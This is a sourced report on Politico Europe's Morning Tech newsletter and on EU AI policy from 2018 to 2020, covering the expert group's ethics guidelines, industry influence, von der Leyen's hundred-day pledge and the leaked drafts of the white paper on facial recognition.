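# Politico Europe's Morning Tech and EU AI policy before the AI Act, 2018 to 2020

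## How Politico Europe's policy newsletters worked

Morning Tech is the technology-policy newsletter of Politico Europe, a Brussels news organisation that covers the European Union. It goes to subscribers of Politico Pro, a service Politico sells to organisations by policy area, and its readers follow EU lawmaking for their work. From 2018 to 2020 they had a new subject to follow, as the European Commission, the EU's executive body, worked out whether and how to regulate artificial intelligence. That work led to the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021.

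This section draws on trade-press interviews with Politico's managers, surveys, reporters' biographies and a former employee's recollections, but not on any issues of Morning Tech. Most of these sources cover Politico Europe or Pro as a whole, so applying them to one newsletter requires some inference.

Politico began in Washington in 2007. In September 2014 it formed a joint venture with the German publisher Axel Springer, and that December the venture bought European Voice, a small Brussels newspaper with a specialist readership. Politico Europe replaced the paper in April 2015, and Pro followed in September. Morning Tech existed by the end of that year, since the reporter Laura Kayali contributed to it while working at Politico between September and December 2015 (Roush, 2018, *Politico hires Kayali to cover tech in Europe*). The same article describes Morning Tech as a daily newsletter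 for Pro subscribers. Politico's Washington newsroom has a separate newsletter of the same name, for which it hired a writer in 2019 (Roush, 2019, *Politico hires Levine to write the Morning Tech newsletter*), so a reference to "Politico's Morning Tech" can mean either one.

### From the source to the inbox

The fullest inside account is an essay in the Australian magazine Inside Story by a reporter who came to Politico with European Voice. The writer is almost certainly James Panichi. *Panichi, James*, a library index from European Sources Online, lists Politico articles he wrote in 2015 and 2016 with Quentin Ariès, the colleague who appears throughout the essay. Panichi later moved to MLex, a competitor, and his recollections stop before 2018, when the period covered by this report begins.

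He describes the presentation that the new American managers gave on their first day. The business would rely on "verticals", expensive, paywalled streams of detailed articles and emails, each covering a single policy area. A vertical needed few readers, as long as they were rich and needed the information badly enough. The free material, including the daily Brussels Playbook newsletter, would attract readers, some of whom would then pay.

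Much of the information in the verticals came from people with a stake in the policy. Panichi and Ariès covered lobbying, and in the Inside Story essay Panichi recalls getting stories from conversations around town, often with specialists no journalist had contacted before. They met lobbyists over lunch or coffee, and Politico paid. They also used public records. Jean-Claude Juncker, who became Commission president in 2014, allowed commissioners, their political staff and the most senior officials to meet only lobbyists who had signed the EU's transparency register, and the Commission began listing the meetings online. By comparing the register with the list of meetings, a reporter could work out which interests had reached which officials, then use the EU's freedom-of-information rules to learn more.

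Official channels also supplied a good deal of information. The Council of the European Union's 2026 study *Live from Brussels II* reports that Brussels correspondents surveyed in 2021 relied heavily on the EU institutions' press services, and particularly on off-the-record briefings. That finding covers the whole press corps, and Politico's reporters may have worked differently. There is some early evidence of friction. In November 2015, the blogger Jon Worth wrote in *Blogger attacks Politico Europe* that Commission officials had spoken at events in a personal capacity and found their remarks in Politico the next day as an exclusive. He expected them to start leaving comment to their spokespeople. The complaint he heard most often was about factual errors, which Politico's editor said the paper corrected. Worth had no access to Pro, so his criticism applies to the free articles.

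Who turned all this into a technology newsletter? Independent notices and biographies identify four reporters on the relevant beats:

- Laura Kayali returned to Politico to cover technology on 5 November 2018, from the Brussels newsroom of the French outlet Contexte, as Roush reported.
- Laurens Cerulus covered cybersecurity, privacy and data protection, according to a conference biography, CYBERSEC Forum's *Laurens Cerulus* (2018).
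- Janosch Delcker became full-time AI correspondent in January 2018, by the account on Delcker's own website. Thompson (2020), in *Delcker to exit Politico*, reported that he would leave at the end of November 2020.
- Melissa Heikkilä came from The Economist to cover technology, starting in an August that was probably August 2019. The notice in Talking Biz News carries no year, but it mentions her most-read stories of 2018.

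Delcker's post matters most here because it gave Politico a full-time AI reporter for almost the whole period, starting months before the Commission appointed its advisers. re:publica's *Janosch Delcker*, a speaker profile, calls him the world's first AI correspondent, which is hard to check. None of these notices shows who wrote Morning Tech on a given day between 2018 and 2020. Kayali is the only named reporter with a documented link to the newsletter, and that was for some months in 2015.

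### What subscribers paid and what they did with it

In April 2018 Politico offered twelve Pro packages in Europe, including one on technology and another on data and digitisation. Digiday's *Half of Politico Europe’s revenues come from paid subscriptions* lists all twelve and reports that Politico had 63 journalists in Europe at the time, 44 of them in Brussels. According to Digiday's *How Politico Europe grew its subscriptions business by 50 percent in 2018*, from early 2019, a package cost at least €7,000 a year for up to five logins. The price rose with every five additional logins, reaching the low six figures for the largest customers.

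Politico told Digiday that its European revenue in 2018 was just under €20 million, with just under half from subscriptions and the rest from advertising and events. It also said that more than 90 percent of subscribers renewed. At €7,000 or more per subscription, less than €10 million means at most about 1,400 paying organisations across all twelve policy areas, and probably far fewer, since many would have bought more than the minimum. How many took the technology package is unknown. Subscriptions had grown quickly since March 2016, when, according to Digiday's *In a year, Politico Europe grows to a 45-person newsroom*, just over 200 organisations subscribed at an average of about €7,000, or about €1.4 million a year in total.

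Digiday reported in April 2018 that lobbyists, trade organisation staff and government-affairs professionals made up a large proportion of Pro's readers, and that they used the service to save research time when preparing to lobby. Regulators, lawyers and investors also read it, according to The Brussels Times' *A gold rush for the top media spot in Brussels*. Lobbyists also gave reporters information, and their employers paid to read the resulting coverage.

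In the autumn of 2018 Politico added Pro Intelligence, a searchable database that customers could buy on top of a Pro package. A subscriber who entered the key term "data protection" would get new legislative documents, debate transcripts and ministers' tweets on the subject in one feed, alongside Politico's newsletters. Politico told Digiday that the database held 24 million votes and 700,000 amendments, with records dating to the first session of the European Parliament in 1979.

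For AI policy in these years, that archive would have been of limited use, and the reason lies in how an EU law begins. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose one. On an unfamiliar subject it often starts by asking outsiders for advice. In the European Commission's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a call for applicants, it announced that its AI advisers' recommendations would feed into policy development and the evaluation of legislation, and in June 2018 it appointed 52 of them, from academia, business and civil society. The next step may be a white paper, a document that sets out policy options for comment before any law is proposed; the one on AI came out in February 2020. The Commission then holds a public consultation, in which companies, governments, campaign groups and individuals send in their views. Its officials weigh the replies, estimate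 the effects of the options and draft a proposal, which the commissioners adopt together. Only after that do the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, start amending the text. (Many laws skip the white paper, and some skip the experts.)

Until April 2021, there was no AI bill to amend. Lobbyists wanted to know what Commission officials were considering, which adviser was pushing for what, and when a draft would circulate. Much of this was unwritten or in unpublished papers, so a reporter with the right contacts could supply it when a database could not. At this stage, subscribers could still hope to change the choice of policy as well as its wording.

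### How much influence it had

The usual evidence for Politico's standing in Brussels is a survey that the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller commissioned. Its pollster, ComRes (2018), interviewed 230 "EU influencers" online between 13 March and 25 May 2018: 76 members of the European Parliament, 43 staff of EU institutions and 111 Brussels opinion formers. Politico ranked first, with 69 percent calling it "very" or "fairly" influential, followed by the Financial Times with 62 percent. *Politico and Financial Times seen as most influential media sources* (Forsdick, 2018) reports that Politico led in all three groups and that the opinion formers included journalists.

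Politico's seven-point lead in a sample of 230 amounts to about 16 people, so it was narrow. It was also quite new, and it did not last. In a ComRes (2016) survey from the winter of 2015–16, 15 percent of respondents called Politico "very influential", against 25 percent for the Financial Times. By November 2020 the Financial Times was ahead on the broader measure with 81 percent, though Politico was still the outlet that respondents most often called "very influential" (BCW, *Financial Times’ Influence Surges, Topping 2020 EU Media Poll*, 2020). Throughout, people rated their own contacts above any publication. In 2018, 93 percent said that colleagues influenced their decisions, and the same share said this of personal contacts.

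These surveys measured the reputation of Politico as a whole. They did not ask about Morning Tech, and respondents may have been thinking of the free Playbook. Later findings in BCW's *EU Media Poll 2022* (2022) bear on why a paid policy newsletter might matter. Respondents who rated Politico "very" influential most often gave insider access as the reason, and 79 percent of all respondents named email newsletters as a usual source of information. In the Council of the European Union's 2026 survey, 88 percent of Brussels correspondents put Politico among the three outlets that do most to set the agenda there. Only 143 of the 917 journalists invited completed that survey, and it came six years after the period covered here, but it suggests that a story in Politico could reach well beyond its paying subscribers.

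### Whether the money shaped the coverage

Politico's technology policy newsletter made its money from organisations with an interest in that policy, so readers might suspect that those organisations influenced its coverage. Kate Day, then Politico's editorial director for growth, told Digiday in 2016 that Politico knew "a huge amount" about its Pro readers and used its close relationship with them to decide which articles to commission. Paying readers therefore influenced which subjects Politico covered, but there is little evidence on whether they influenced what its reporters concluded.

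Google sponsored Brussels Playbook in 2015, while the Commission was investigating the company for breaches of competition law. ProMarket's *If journalists want to save journalism they should stop asking Google*, an opinion piece from 2019, treats the timing as no coincidence and argues that money always buys influence, but gives no example of a Playbook item that changed because of the sponsorship. A rival publisher, who had a commercial interest in the comparison, told Press Gazette that his own outlet does not "sell influence through ads or events".

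Day argued in 2025 that a broad base of subscribers protects a publisher from depending too heavily on any one of them (Maher, 2025, *Politico Europe reports ‘significant growth’ as its team reaches 350 people*). The 2018 figures partly support this, since a customer paying €100,000 would have provided about half a percent of that year's revenue, which Politico could have afforded to lose. The argument is weaker where many customers want the same thing, as technology companies might when the Commission considers regulating them. An editor could then come to see the subject as the renewing subscribers do, even though no single cancellation would matter.

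Panichi's experience is evidence against that worry. He and Ariès wrote critically about lobbying, including by tobacco companies, and he recalls in the Inside Story essay that his editors backed them as the pressure grew. He complained instead that the editors cared more about the big political stories, which were free to read, than about the specialist coverage that paid for them. The New World's *Politico’s rather awkward sponsor* describes a later case, in which London Playbook covered a jury verdict against Meta in an issue that Meta had sponsored. Neither case involves Morning Tech. The independent record contains no mention of Morning Tech's sponsors in 2018–2020 and no claim that a sponsor or subscriber altered its reporting.

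### What can be known about its AI coverage

Morning Tech probably covered AI policy, since it was a daily newsletter on technology policy, Politico employed an AI correspondent, and the Commission was working on the subject in the same city. A newsletter published every working day would have run to roughly 400 issues between the appointment of the experts in June 2018 and the white paper of February 2020. Without those issues, nobody can say how often AI appeared, which stories Morning Tech reported first, how it described the companies and campaigners involved, or whether it was accurate.

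Summaries by others fill little of that gap. In 2018 the International Association of Privacy Professionals summarised for its members a Politico report in which Pekka Ala-Pietilä, the chair of the expert group, advised Europeans not to overregulate AI if they wanted to stay competitive. The summary, *EU ethics chair warns against premature regulation of AI*, credits Politico but doesn't mention Morning Tech, and the report may well have been an ordinary website article. Such summaries are also a skewed sample, because other outlets pick up striking interviews and leaked drafts but ignore the short daily notes on meetings and timetables, which may have been most of what subscribers paid for.

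## The expert group and its ethics guidelines

The expert group that Ala-Pietilä chaired grew out of *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, the AI strategy that the European Commission published on 25 April 2018. The strategy aimed to increase investment in AI and its use across the economy, to prepare workers for the changes it would bring, and to ensure "an appropriate ethical and legal framework". Investment came first, probably because Europe was behind North America. In 2016 private investors put about €2.4–3.2 billion into AI in Europe and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America, five to six times as much. The Commission planned to raise its own AI research spending to about €1.5 billion by the end of 2020, and wanted public and private investment across the EU to exceed €20 billion a year over the following decade.

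The plan was more modest on ethics. The Commission promised draft guidelines by the end of the year, said self-regulation could provide a first set of benchmarks, and said it would review existing laws if necessary. It also argued that European values were good for business, because building trust through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law due to take effect a month later, gave Europe a "competitive edge".

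### The 52 members

Nearly 500 people applied to join the group, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). Nathalie Smuha (2019) reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the 52 people the Commission chose came from 28 countries and that 44 percent were women. Smuha coordinated the group at the Commission, so her article is both a detailed inside account and a defence of the group's work.

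In *No red lines*, an article based on interviews with members of the expert group, Klöver and Fanta counted the members by employer. Twenty-three worked for companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. With trade associations included, industry had 26 members, exactly half the group. Ten members came from organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights, and only four were specialists in ethics.

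The group's members included Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz; Ursula Pachl, who represented BEUC, the European consumer organisation; Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who headed DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft; and Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) record that Tallinn attended on 27 June 2018, but they attribute no remarks to individual members, so his views there are unknown.

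The Commission asked for two documents, and members split into two working groups, one for each. The first document was a set of ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, which ran to 41 pages when finished. The second was a set of policy and investment recommendations for the EU institutions and national governments. At the first meeting, someone argued that consumers would need a legal framework as well as an ethical one, and the officials agreed that implementation would have to cover legal protections. Another suggestion was that instructions for applying the guidelines might fit on a single A4 page.

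### From the December draft to the April text

The group had six months to write a draft and three more to revise it, which Smuha calls very short for a body of that size with two reports to produce. It published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. The consultation received more than 500 comments before it closed on 1 February 2019, and national government officials gave their views at a meeting in January. The final Ethics Guidelines followed on 8 April.

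In the draft, trustworthy AI had two components: an "ethical purpose", which included obeying the law, and technical robustness. Many commenters objected that this mixed up ethics and law. Some suspected "ethics washing", the use of voluntary principles to keep binding rules away. The group set up a small legal task force to go through the text, and the final version has three components:

- Lawful: the system and the people responsible for it comply with the laws that apply to them.
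- Ethical: they also respect ethical principles, since the law can lag behind technology or fail to fit a particular problem.
- Robust: the system works reliably, both technically and in its social setting, because well-meant systems can still do harm.

The ethical component rests on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Explicability means that people can find out how a system reaches its decisions and who is responsible for them. The draft had a fifth principle, beneficence or "do good", which the group dropped from the final version. Smuha lists it among the most controversial points in the group's discussions.

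The expert group reduced the draft's ten requirements to seven, mostly by merging them. It combined human oversight with respect for human autonomy, robustness with safety, data governance with privacy, and "design for all" with non-discrimination. Transparency and accountability remained separate requirements. Societal and environmental well-being was the only new heading, though the draft had touched on the environment under its principle of avoiding harm.

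Commenters also found the phrase "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" too narrow and wanted the framework to apply to every system used in Europe, wherever its developers were based. This was hard to reconcile with the hope of a European advantage, because a standard that anyone can adopt does little to distinguish European products.

### A hiring tool on the assessment list

The last chapter of the guidelines turns the seven requirements into an assessment list, a set of questions for organisations that develop or use AI. Suppose a company buys software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and the developer trained it on records of the company's past hires. The middle column below follows Smuha's summary of each requirement. The questions on the right are illustrations, not wording from the list.

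| Requirement | What it includes | Questions for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, human agency, human oversight | Can a recruiter overrule the ranking, and does anyone ever do so? |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resilience to attack, fall-back plan, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility | Does the same CV get the same score twice? Can applicants raise their score with hidden keywords? |
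| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy, data quality and integrity, access to data | Who can see the CVs? Are the old hiring records a sound basis for training? |
| Transparency | Traceability, explainability, communication | Do applicants know that software ranks them? Can the company explain a low rank? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, stakeholder participation | Do equally qualified women and men score alike? Can a blind applicant use the form? |
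| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, social impact, society and democracy | What happens to people with low scores if most employers in a trade use the same tool? |
| Accountability | Auditability, reporting of harm, trade-offs, redress | Can an outsider audit the tool? Who puts a wrongful rejection right? |

Suppose the company finds that the tool ranks women below equally qualified men. The software probably learned this from training data in which recruiters had favoured men. To measure the gap and check that a fix works, the company needs to know each applicant's sex, but protecting privacy is a reason to collect less personal data. The expert group had already asked organisations in December to record such trade-offs. After the consultation it added a section on them, under which an organisation should not go ahead with the system in that form if no ethically acceptable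 trade-off exists.

The pilot version of the list includes general questions on these points, such as whether the organisation had assessed the effects on fundamental rights. The revised list of 2020 is more specific. The version in the Insight Centre's *Fundamental Rights* lists sex, race, disability, age and other grounds of discrimination, and includes a question on whether the organisation has a process for testing and monitoring bias.

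A company could answer every question on the guidelines' assessment list honestly, find problems with its AI system and keep using it. The guidelines carry no penalty, and completing the list does not show that a system is legal. Any legal duties come from elsewhere, chiefly EU discrimination law and the GDPR, which limits decisions software makes about people without human involvement.

### Red lines, long-term risks and industry influence

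Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops they proposed four, according to Klöver and Fanta: autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Metzinger told the two journalists that industry members then pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed, and it was removed. Pachl named Bonefeld-Dahl, who declined to comment, as one of those responsible. In slides for a European Parliament event in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated".

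All four subjects appear in the December draft, but under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI" and with a note that members had not agreed on them. The group had therefore chosen a milder heading before the public saw any text. In the final version they remained concerns, to be weighed case by case. The general rule about unacceptable trade-offs came closest to a red line, and it leaves each organisation to judge whether its own system crosses one.

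The draft guidelines named three developments that seemed improbable or very distant but might do great harm: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that reach moral judgements and act on them independently), and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. Smuha reports that members argued about this passage until the last hour of their last meeting. They eventually kept a short, general paragraph on longer-term concerns and moved the examples to a footnote, which records that many members thought them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta write that the section disappeared completely, which overstates the cut.

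They also report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, had threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed. So at least some of the pressure came from outside industry, and Smuha says that the divisions on the most controversial points often did not follow the members' professional backgrounds. The mathematician Olle Häggström shared Metzinger's disappointment with the result in a blog post (Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). Häggström was not a member, but he had helped Metzinger with text that the group did not adopt.

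Smuha's main reply to the charge of industry influence is that the group adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no faction could impose its views, and that any member could have written a dissenting opinion but none did. This reply is weaker than it looks because the complaint is about deletions. A consensus rule stops any faction, including industry, from forcing a sentence in, but it also lets any faction block one. The signatures show only that each member preferred signing the text to refusing it. Metzinger signed, and in an opinion article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the guidelines a compromise he was "not proud" of but also the best document in the world on the subject.

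Her other reply, to critics who blamed the group for producing voluntary guidelines, is stronger. The Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, and expert groups have no power to make law.

### The pilot and the June 2019 recommendations

The members wanted to test the assessment list on real cases before publishing it but ran out of time, so they released it as a pilot version. The formal trial began in June 2019 and had more than 350 participants, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. They could fill in a survey, share their experience on the Commission's online forum (the AI Alliance), or volunteer for in-depth interviews. The trial closed on 1 December, and the group issued its revised list in July 2020, along with a prototype web tool.

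More broadly, Metzinger accused companies, and sometimes politicians, of discussing ethics in order to put off legislation. Klöver and Fanta found some support for this in the group's timetable. The group had stopped work on its policy recommendations in November 2018 because it feared finishing the guidelines late. Klöver and Fanta argued that the delay suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility for drafting the recommendations, and Pachl expected a difficult time.

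The group published 33 recommendations on 26 June 2019, eleven weeks after the guidelines. Many concerned investment, skills and research, but in the section on regulation the group went well beyond voluntary ethics and asked policymakers to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns". For systems that could significantly affect people's lives, it asked them to consider compulsory record-keeping, auditing and checks before use.

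This was a risk-based approach, in which legal duties grow with the harm a system could do. The December draft had already contrasted software that recommends songs with software that recommends a critical medical treatment. A hiring tool would probably face stricter rules because it can decide whether someone gets a job. Several questions on the voluntary list would then become legal obligations.

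These recommendations count against the strong form of the ethics-washing charge, because a group in which industry held half the seats had advised the Commission to consider binding law, including for the uses that industry members had refused to call red lines. The wording was cautious, though, since advice to "explore" a rule doesn't commit anyone to adopting it. The charge that the guidelines delayed legislation is harder to settle, because nobody knows whether the Commission would have legislated sooner without them. The Commission later said that the seven requirements were guiding its legislative work.

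### Was ethics a competitive advantage?

Supporters of the strategy offered two reasons why ethics might be good for business. The expert group argued in its draft that people would adopt AI more readily if they trusted it, which would help European companies grow. In January 2019, an official wrote in the European Commission's *Towards a Trustworthy AI "Made in Europe"* that trustworthiness could become "a distinct European quality mark".

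The most persistent critics were Daniel Castro and Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that Castro directed. Castro was also vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). In a Euronews opinion article, Chivot and Castro (2019) urged Europe to "play hardball" and concentrate on investment, skills, data and rules that would help it outcompete China. In March, Castro told Politico that the EU's approach was "naive" (ITIF 2019). He compared Europe to an ethical racing driver who loses because the car is too slow. When the guidelines came out in April, Chivot told Fortune that competing on ethics was "a losing strategy" (ITIF 2019).

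The group's chair, Ala-Pietilä, had given Politico a warning about overregulation in 2018 that was similar to Castro's. Klöver and Fanta note that Ala-Pietilä sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP. The expert group conceded part of Castro's argument in its draft, writing that Europe could spread its ethical approach only if it was "competitive at global level".

Castro made the case most fully that August in another Euronews article, *Europe will be left behind if it focuses on ethics* (Castro, 2019). ITIF summarises it as an attack on three assumptions: that customers want AI that is ethical by design, that other countries do not care about AI ethics, and that Europeans are better than others at making ethical systems.

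He was largely right about other countries. Singapore, Japan, Canada and Dubai had all made ethical principles part of their AI strategies, as Smuha notes, and the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe were working on the subject. Metzinger could still say that the United States and China had nothing comparable to the guidelines, but anyone can copy a detailed document, so being first with one is a short-lived advantage. The Commission could cite its experience with privacy law to show that Europeans were skilled at building ethical systems, but experience of writing rules is weak evidence of engineering skill.

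Metzinger continued to defend the commercial idea. In an interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021), he said that trustworthiness might give Europe a unique selling point, but admitted that Europe had already lost to the United States and China in some areas. EU policy later moved in Castro's direction. Csernatoni (2025) describes a turn towards deregulation, which its supporters presented as essential for keeping pace with American and Chinese companies, and warns that it could weaken democratic safeguards. This turn shows that policymakers came to fear falling behind, but it doesn't establish that ethics had held European companies back. The gap in private investment already existed in 2016, before the guidelines did.

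Castro's objection about customer demand for ethical AI is strongest for products whose buyers are not the people at risk. An employer pays for a hiring tool, but its mistakes harm rejected applicants, whose wish for a fair tool may never reach the company that sells it. A quality mark does little to address this problem, but binding rules would, at least within the EU, because they would stop suppliers, wherever they were based, from undercutting rivals by leaving the safeguards out. The rules would not make European systems better or cheaper in the rest of the world, which was Castro's larger worry. By the time his August article appeared, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president-elect, had already promised legislation.

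## From the hundred-day pledge to the leaked drafts

In *A Union that strives for more*, her programme as a candidate for the Commission presidency, von der Leyen (2019) made the promise in one sentence: "In my first 100 days in office, I will put forward legislation for a ..." to AI's "human and ethical implications". She set the same deadline for a European Green Deal, a legal instrument on minimum wages and binding measures on pay transparency.

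Von der Leyen had promised only a formal bill within 100 days, since the Commission proposes laws but cannot pass them. She left the bill's content almost entirely open, naming no uses of AI to restrict and no duties to impose. In the next sentence, she asked that the legislation also look at using big data to create wealth. No one could have enforced the pledge, because the guidelines containing it were a political programme.

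Parliament elected Ursula von der Leyen on 16 July 2019, and her Commission took office on 1 December. Counting that as day one, the hundredth day was 9 March 2020. The Commission published its AI White Paper on 19 February, day 81, which was before the deadline, but the paper was not legislation.

### How a law became a white paper

On 10 September 2019 von der Leyen nominated Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, as an executive vice-president responsible for digital policy, as Covington's *Margrethe Vestager re-appointed as Competition Commissioner and given a broader digital mandate* (2019) reports. According to Mondaq's *Commissioner Vestager's Mission Letter*, the letter setting out her duties required legislative proposals to be based on evidence, wide consultation and an impact assessment (an estimate of what each option would cost and achieve), which an independent board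 would review.

Those conditions were hard to reconcile with the pledge. The Commission's standard public consultation lasts twelve weeks, or 84 days, which would have left 16 days for everything else. That autumn, *Europe Sets Sights on AI Regulation Within 100 Days*, by the consultancy Access Partnership, warned that the deadline might leave the consequences of a law poorly thought through. It also told companies that they had a "window of opportunity" to explain themselves to policymakers.

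Vestager's wording was softer than von der Leyen's. Digital Watch's *Vestager promises EU ethical rules for AI* reports that at her confirmation hearing in Parliament she promised ethical, human-centred rules on AI within the hundred days, but also said she would be careful not to over-regulate. When Parliament approved the whole Commission in late November, by 461 votes to 157, the press was still reporting a promise of legislation, as in ITPro's *European Commission's new president pledges action on AI*.

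By mid-December, officials had drafted a white paper instead, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, which describes the leaked draft in *The Regulation of AI*. The decision must therefore have come within about two weeks of the Commission taking office, and possibly before. The Commission confirmed the plan in its work programme for 2020, due on 29 January, which listed the white paper as "non-legislative" and scheduled a legislative follow-up, with an impact assessment, for the last quarter of the year. The proposal arrived in April 2021, more than sixteen months after von der Leyen took office.

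The trade association Eurosmart thought the white paper kept the promise. Its briefing on the draft, *AI*, described the pledge as one to present "an initiative" on AI. A legal commentary on Mondaq found that the white paper fell short of the binding legislation announced. The commentary was right, as the Commission's own label of "non-legislative" shows.

Von der Leyen did not publicly withdraw the pledge when the paper appeared. The European Commission wrote in the AI White Paper that she had announced a "coordinated European approach", leaving out the word "legislation", and she did not mention the hundred days in her speech that day (von der Leyen, 2020, *Press remarks by President von der Leyen on the Commission's new strategy*). Her reasons therefore have to be inferred. The most likely is that the Commission could have met the deadline only by skipping the consultation and impact assessment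 she had demanded.

### The December and January drafts

The December draft ran to 18 pages and offered five options: a voluntary label for trustworthy AI, special rules for public authorities and for facial recognition, binding requirements for high-risk applications, changes to safety and liability law, and a system of national supervision. Officials favoured combining the last three, according to Stolton's story for the Brussels news site Euractiv, *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’*. They did not recommend the second option, which included the possible ban on facial recognition in public places.

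Press accounts disagree about how long the ban would have lasted. Some give "up to five years" and others five. Stolton quotes the draft, in which officials wrote of a prohibition for "a definite period (e.g. 3–5 years)". The "e.g." shows that they had not settled on a length. *European Strategy on artificial intelligence* (Gasparotti and Harta, 2020), from the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, also gives "e.g., three to five years". The law firm Slaughter and May reports three to five years as well.

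The ban would have covered both companies and public bodies while the Commission worked out how to assess the technology's effects and manage its risks. It would have allowed exceptions for research and, if a court agreed, for security. The security exception could have been large, since police and border forces are among the main users of facial recognition. But officials argued against the ban in the same document. *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition* (Drozdiak, 2020) quotes their view that it would be "a far-reaching measure that might hamper the development and uptake" of the technology. They preferred to apply the GDPR fully first.

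A revised draft was dated 21 January 2020. The table compares it with the December version. The December details come from Eurosmart and from Gasparotti and Harta, and the January details come from Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition*.

| Subject | December 2019 | 21 January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in public places | Possible temporary ban, which officials advised against | No ban; possible specific criteria for remote biometric identification |
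| Public authorities | Possible special duties, modelled on a Canadian directive | No special duties |
| High-risk applications | Binding rules, with their content still loose | Binding rules on data, traceability, transparency and human control, with independent checks before use |
| Lower-risk applications | Existing law | Checks after an alleged breach or abuse |
| Voluntary label | Possible | Still possible |
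| Supervision | National authorities | National authorities within a European structure, plus a standing committee of experts |

Dropping the special duties for public authorities attracted much less attention than dropping the ban, though it might have affected more people. Under the Canadian model, an authority using software to decide on benefits, for instance, would have had to assess the system's effects, test its data for bias, offer a means of redress and publish results. On 27 January, six days after the date on the new draft, Vestager told Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee that AI in the public sector needed particularly high standards of transparency and accountability, as Gasparotti and Harta report. Either the Commission meant to secure those standards through its general rules for high-risk applications, or Vestager and the drafters had not yet agreed.

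The definition of "high-risk" was a less visible problem. Stolton reports that an application qualified if it belonged to a sensitive sector or if it could have legal effects or cause injury, death or serious material damage. Gasparotti and Harta report that it had to meet both conditions, as does Eurosmart. They are probably right, because Agence Europe describes the January definition in the same way. The hiring tool from the expert group's assessment list could well have legal effects for a rejected applicant, but the example sectors in the December draft were healthcare, transport, police and the judiciary. If both conditions were required, the tool would have escaped the binding rules unless the Commission added employment to its list of sectors. Gasparotti and Harta also pointed out that a vague definition gives companies a reason to play down their products' risks.

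### How the leak worked

The story broke on Thursday 16 January. That day the American privacy group EPIC published a notice, *EU Leaders to Consider Ban on Face Surveillance* (2020), which credits Politico with reporting that von der Leyen and Vestager were considering a ban. Reuters also reported it on the 16th, according to Brasuell's *EU Could Ban Facial Recognition Tech in Public* (2020). Stolton's story followed on the 17th, as did Drozdiak's for Bloomberg, which she wrote from a separate copy. Muhlberg writes in *EU Ponders Temporary Facial Recognition Ban* that Euractiv obtained the draft first, on the 17th, but the earlier reports contradict that. Euractiv hosted a copy of the full text, which Gasparotti and Harta cite, so outsiders could check the coverage against the document.

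Politico was therefore one of the first two outlets to report the story, though nothing shows which published first. EPIC does not mention Morning Tech, and the report may have appeared on Politico's website, in a newsletter, or both.

Nobody has publicly identified the source of the leak, so the motive is a guess. An official can leak a draft to alert opponents of an option or to rally support for it before colleagues cut it, and a commissioner's staff can use a leak to see who objects. Governments did have reasons to object. Stolton notes that Germany wanted automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports, and that France was planning a legal framework for its use in video surveillance. The leak gave the news outlets an exclusive, and lobbyists who read the December draft on 17 January had 33 days to press for changes before the Commission published the final version.

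Agence Europe, a specialist news service, reported in *European Commission's work programme for 2020 is becoming clearer* that it had received a provisional version of the programme on 27 January, two days before its presentation. This leak was much less valuable than some others because the useful information by then was mostly about timing.

The December draft's recommendation of binding rules for high-risk applications survived into the published paper. The facial recognition ban, which had made the headlines, was gone by the version of 21 January, three working days after the first reports. Reuters reported its removal on 30 January, in a story The Star reprinted as *European Union drops idea of facial recognition ban in public areas* (2020). In February the Financial Times reported it again from a later draft. According to The Irish Times' *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on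 facial recognition tech*, the Commission left any ban to national governments in that draft.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) linked the ban's removal to concerns that stakeholders raised after the draft leaked. The timing barely allows for that, and officials had already advised against the ban in December. Public objections may have made it easier to delete an option that was likely to be dropped anyway.

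Michael Veale, a lecturer in digital policy at University College London, offered a different explanation to MIT Technology Review. The missing moratorium did not surprise him, because in his view Commission officials use early drafts tactically and often take stronger positions in them than in the final text. Rules that might have looked strict on their own would then seem moderate beside an abandoned ban. This explanation fits the case imperfectly, because the draft included an argument against the ban. But most people learned of the ban from headlines rather than from the draft, and the effect on them could have been much the same.

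### The Parliament debate of 10 February

Nine days before publication, members of the European Parliament questioned Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, in Strasbourg. The formal subject was automated decision-making and consumer protection. The Internal Market Committee had put the question to the Commission along with a draft resolution, which it approved with 39 votes in favour and four abstentions.

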